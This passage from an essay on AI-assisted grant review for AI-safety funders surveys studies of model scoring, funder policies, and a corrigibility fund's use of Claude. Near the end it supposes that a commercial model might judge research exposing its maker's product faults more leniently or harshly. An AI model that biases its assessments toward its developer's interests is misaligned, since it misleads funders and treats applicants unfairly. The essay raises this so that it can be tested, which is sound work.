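These models may not be judging the research plan. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when it was given the full text. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that, with published papers, models may recognise topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value. A model that did this with alignment proposals would favour whichever approach is already popular.

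*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on six real proposals with planted flaws. The models usually noticed when a project didn't fit the funder's call, but mostly missed problems of clarity, such as unexplained terms. Experienced reviewers found the models' comments largely valid but too focused on compliance with the rules. Reviewing each section separately worked best. A "council" of five personas, including a sceptic and a cost analyst, took much more computing than a single review but did no better. The personas all came from one model, so they probably missed most of the same flaws.

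Predicting which research will succeed is harder still. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave leading models of the time pairs of ideas for AI research and asked which would do better on standard tests. Without special training, the models did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 11,488 such pairs for training small models on this task. Alignment funders would struggle to build a similar set, because nobody can score most of their past grants by how much safer those grants made AI.

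#### Screening at la Caixa

The la Caixa Foundation in Spain uses AI to look for weak applications to its biomedical programme. In 2025 it flagged 122 of 714, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two experts then briefly review each flagged proposal, and the foundation rejects it only if both agree that it is weak. All other proposals get three full reviews. Even if the experts had confirmed every flag, this would have saved only 17% of the full reviews, without subtracting the time spent on the brief ones.

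The foundation trains its system on successful applications from earlier years. A small field has few of these, and a proposal for an entirely new approach to alignment won't resemble them. AI may be safer for checking simple facts. *The future of grant making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports that AI was most reliable on objective screening criteria in a test at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects.

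#### What funders allow

Most public funders still don't let AI help judge proposals. UKRI's reviewers may use it only to polish their language, and may not enter any part of an application into it. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, for researchers applying for time on public AI computers, bans the use of AI to prepare reviews. In the United States, Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* reports that the National Institutes of Health has barred reviewers from uploading applications to online AI tools since 2023, to protect confidential ideas. It also reports that ARPA-H, a newer health agency, will let models read proposals in one programme.

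UKRI has announced a cautious first test that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. An AI safety funder could do the same with its own archive, without putting any applicant at risk.

#### An AI safety funder that uses AI

At least one funder in the field already uses AI to assess real applications. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes its first round, which drew over 100 applications for between $1,000 and $300,000. The grantmaker read them all and privately noted that about 10% seemed very promising and 15% promising, before giving each application to a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with written instructions on how to assess it.

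This order kept the grantmaker's opinion independent of the model's. It doesn't save any reading, so the AI only adds a second opinion. Confidentiality is harder to protect than in the UK tests because Claude can't be downloaded and run offline.

Applicants may also start tailoring their proposals to the model, as Thelwall and colleagues warn. The fund has published its prompt, so a future applicant could run a draft through the same model many times and revise it until its assessment improves, which they couldn't do with a human reviewer. Keeping the prompt secret would help a little, but applicants could still practise on the same model.

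A further concern is that AI would be judging research meant to constrain AI. Thelwall and colleagues warn that a commercial model may reflect its maker's political priorities, though they don't discuss this case. A company's model might likewise be lenient or harsh towards research that exposes faults in the company's products. Nobody seems to have tested this on grant proposals. A funder could submit the same proposal twice, changing only which company's model the team plans to study, and compare the scores.

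### The methods compared

These are judgements about a field with only a few specialists per subject. Several would be different in a large one.

| Method | Scarcity | Conflicts of interest | Disagreement | One person's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training new reviewers | Eases it later, but takes senior time now | Little change | Unproven on real proposals | Worsens it if trainees copy their mentor |
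| Borrowing from other disciplines | Eases it | Eases them | May worsen it, as outsiders use different standards | Eases it, unless outsiders defer to the one specialist |
| Distributed review | Eases it for the funder, but costs the field more hours | Worsens them, as reviewers are competitors | Eases it by averaging many opinions | Eases it |
| Partial lottery | Little change, as someone must still read everything | Eases them near the cutoff | Avoids having to settle close cases | Eases it near the cutoff, but not at the threshold |
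| AI assistance | Eases it for screening | Removes personal ties, but may add the AI company's interests | Adds one weak opinion | Worsens it if many funders rely on the same model |
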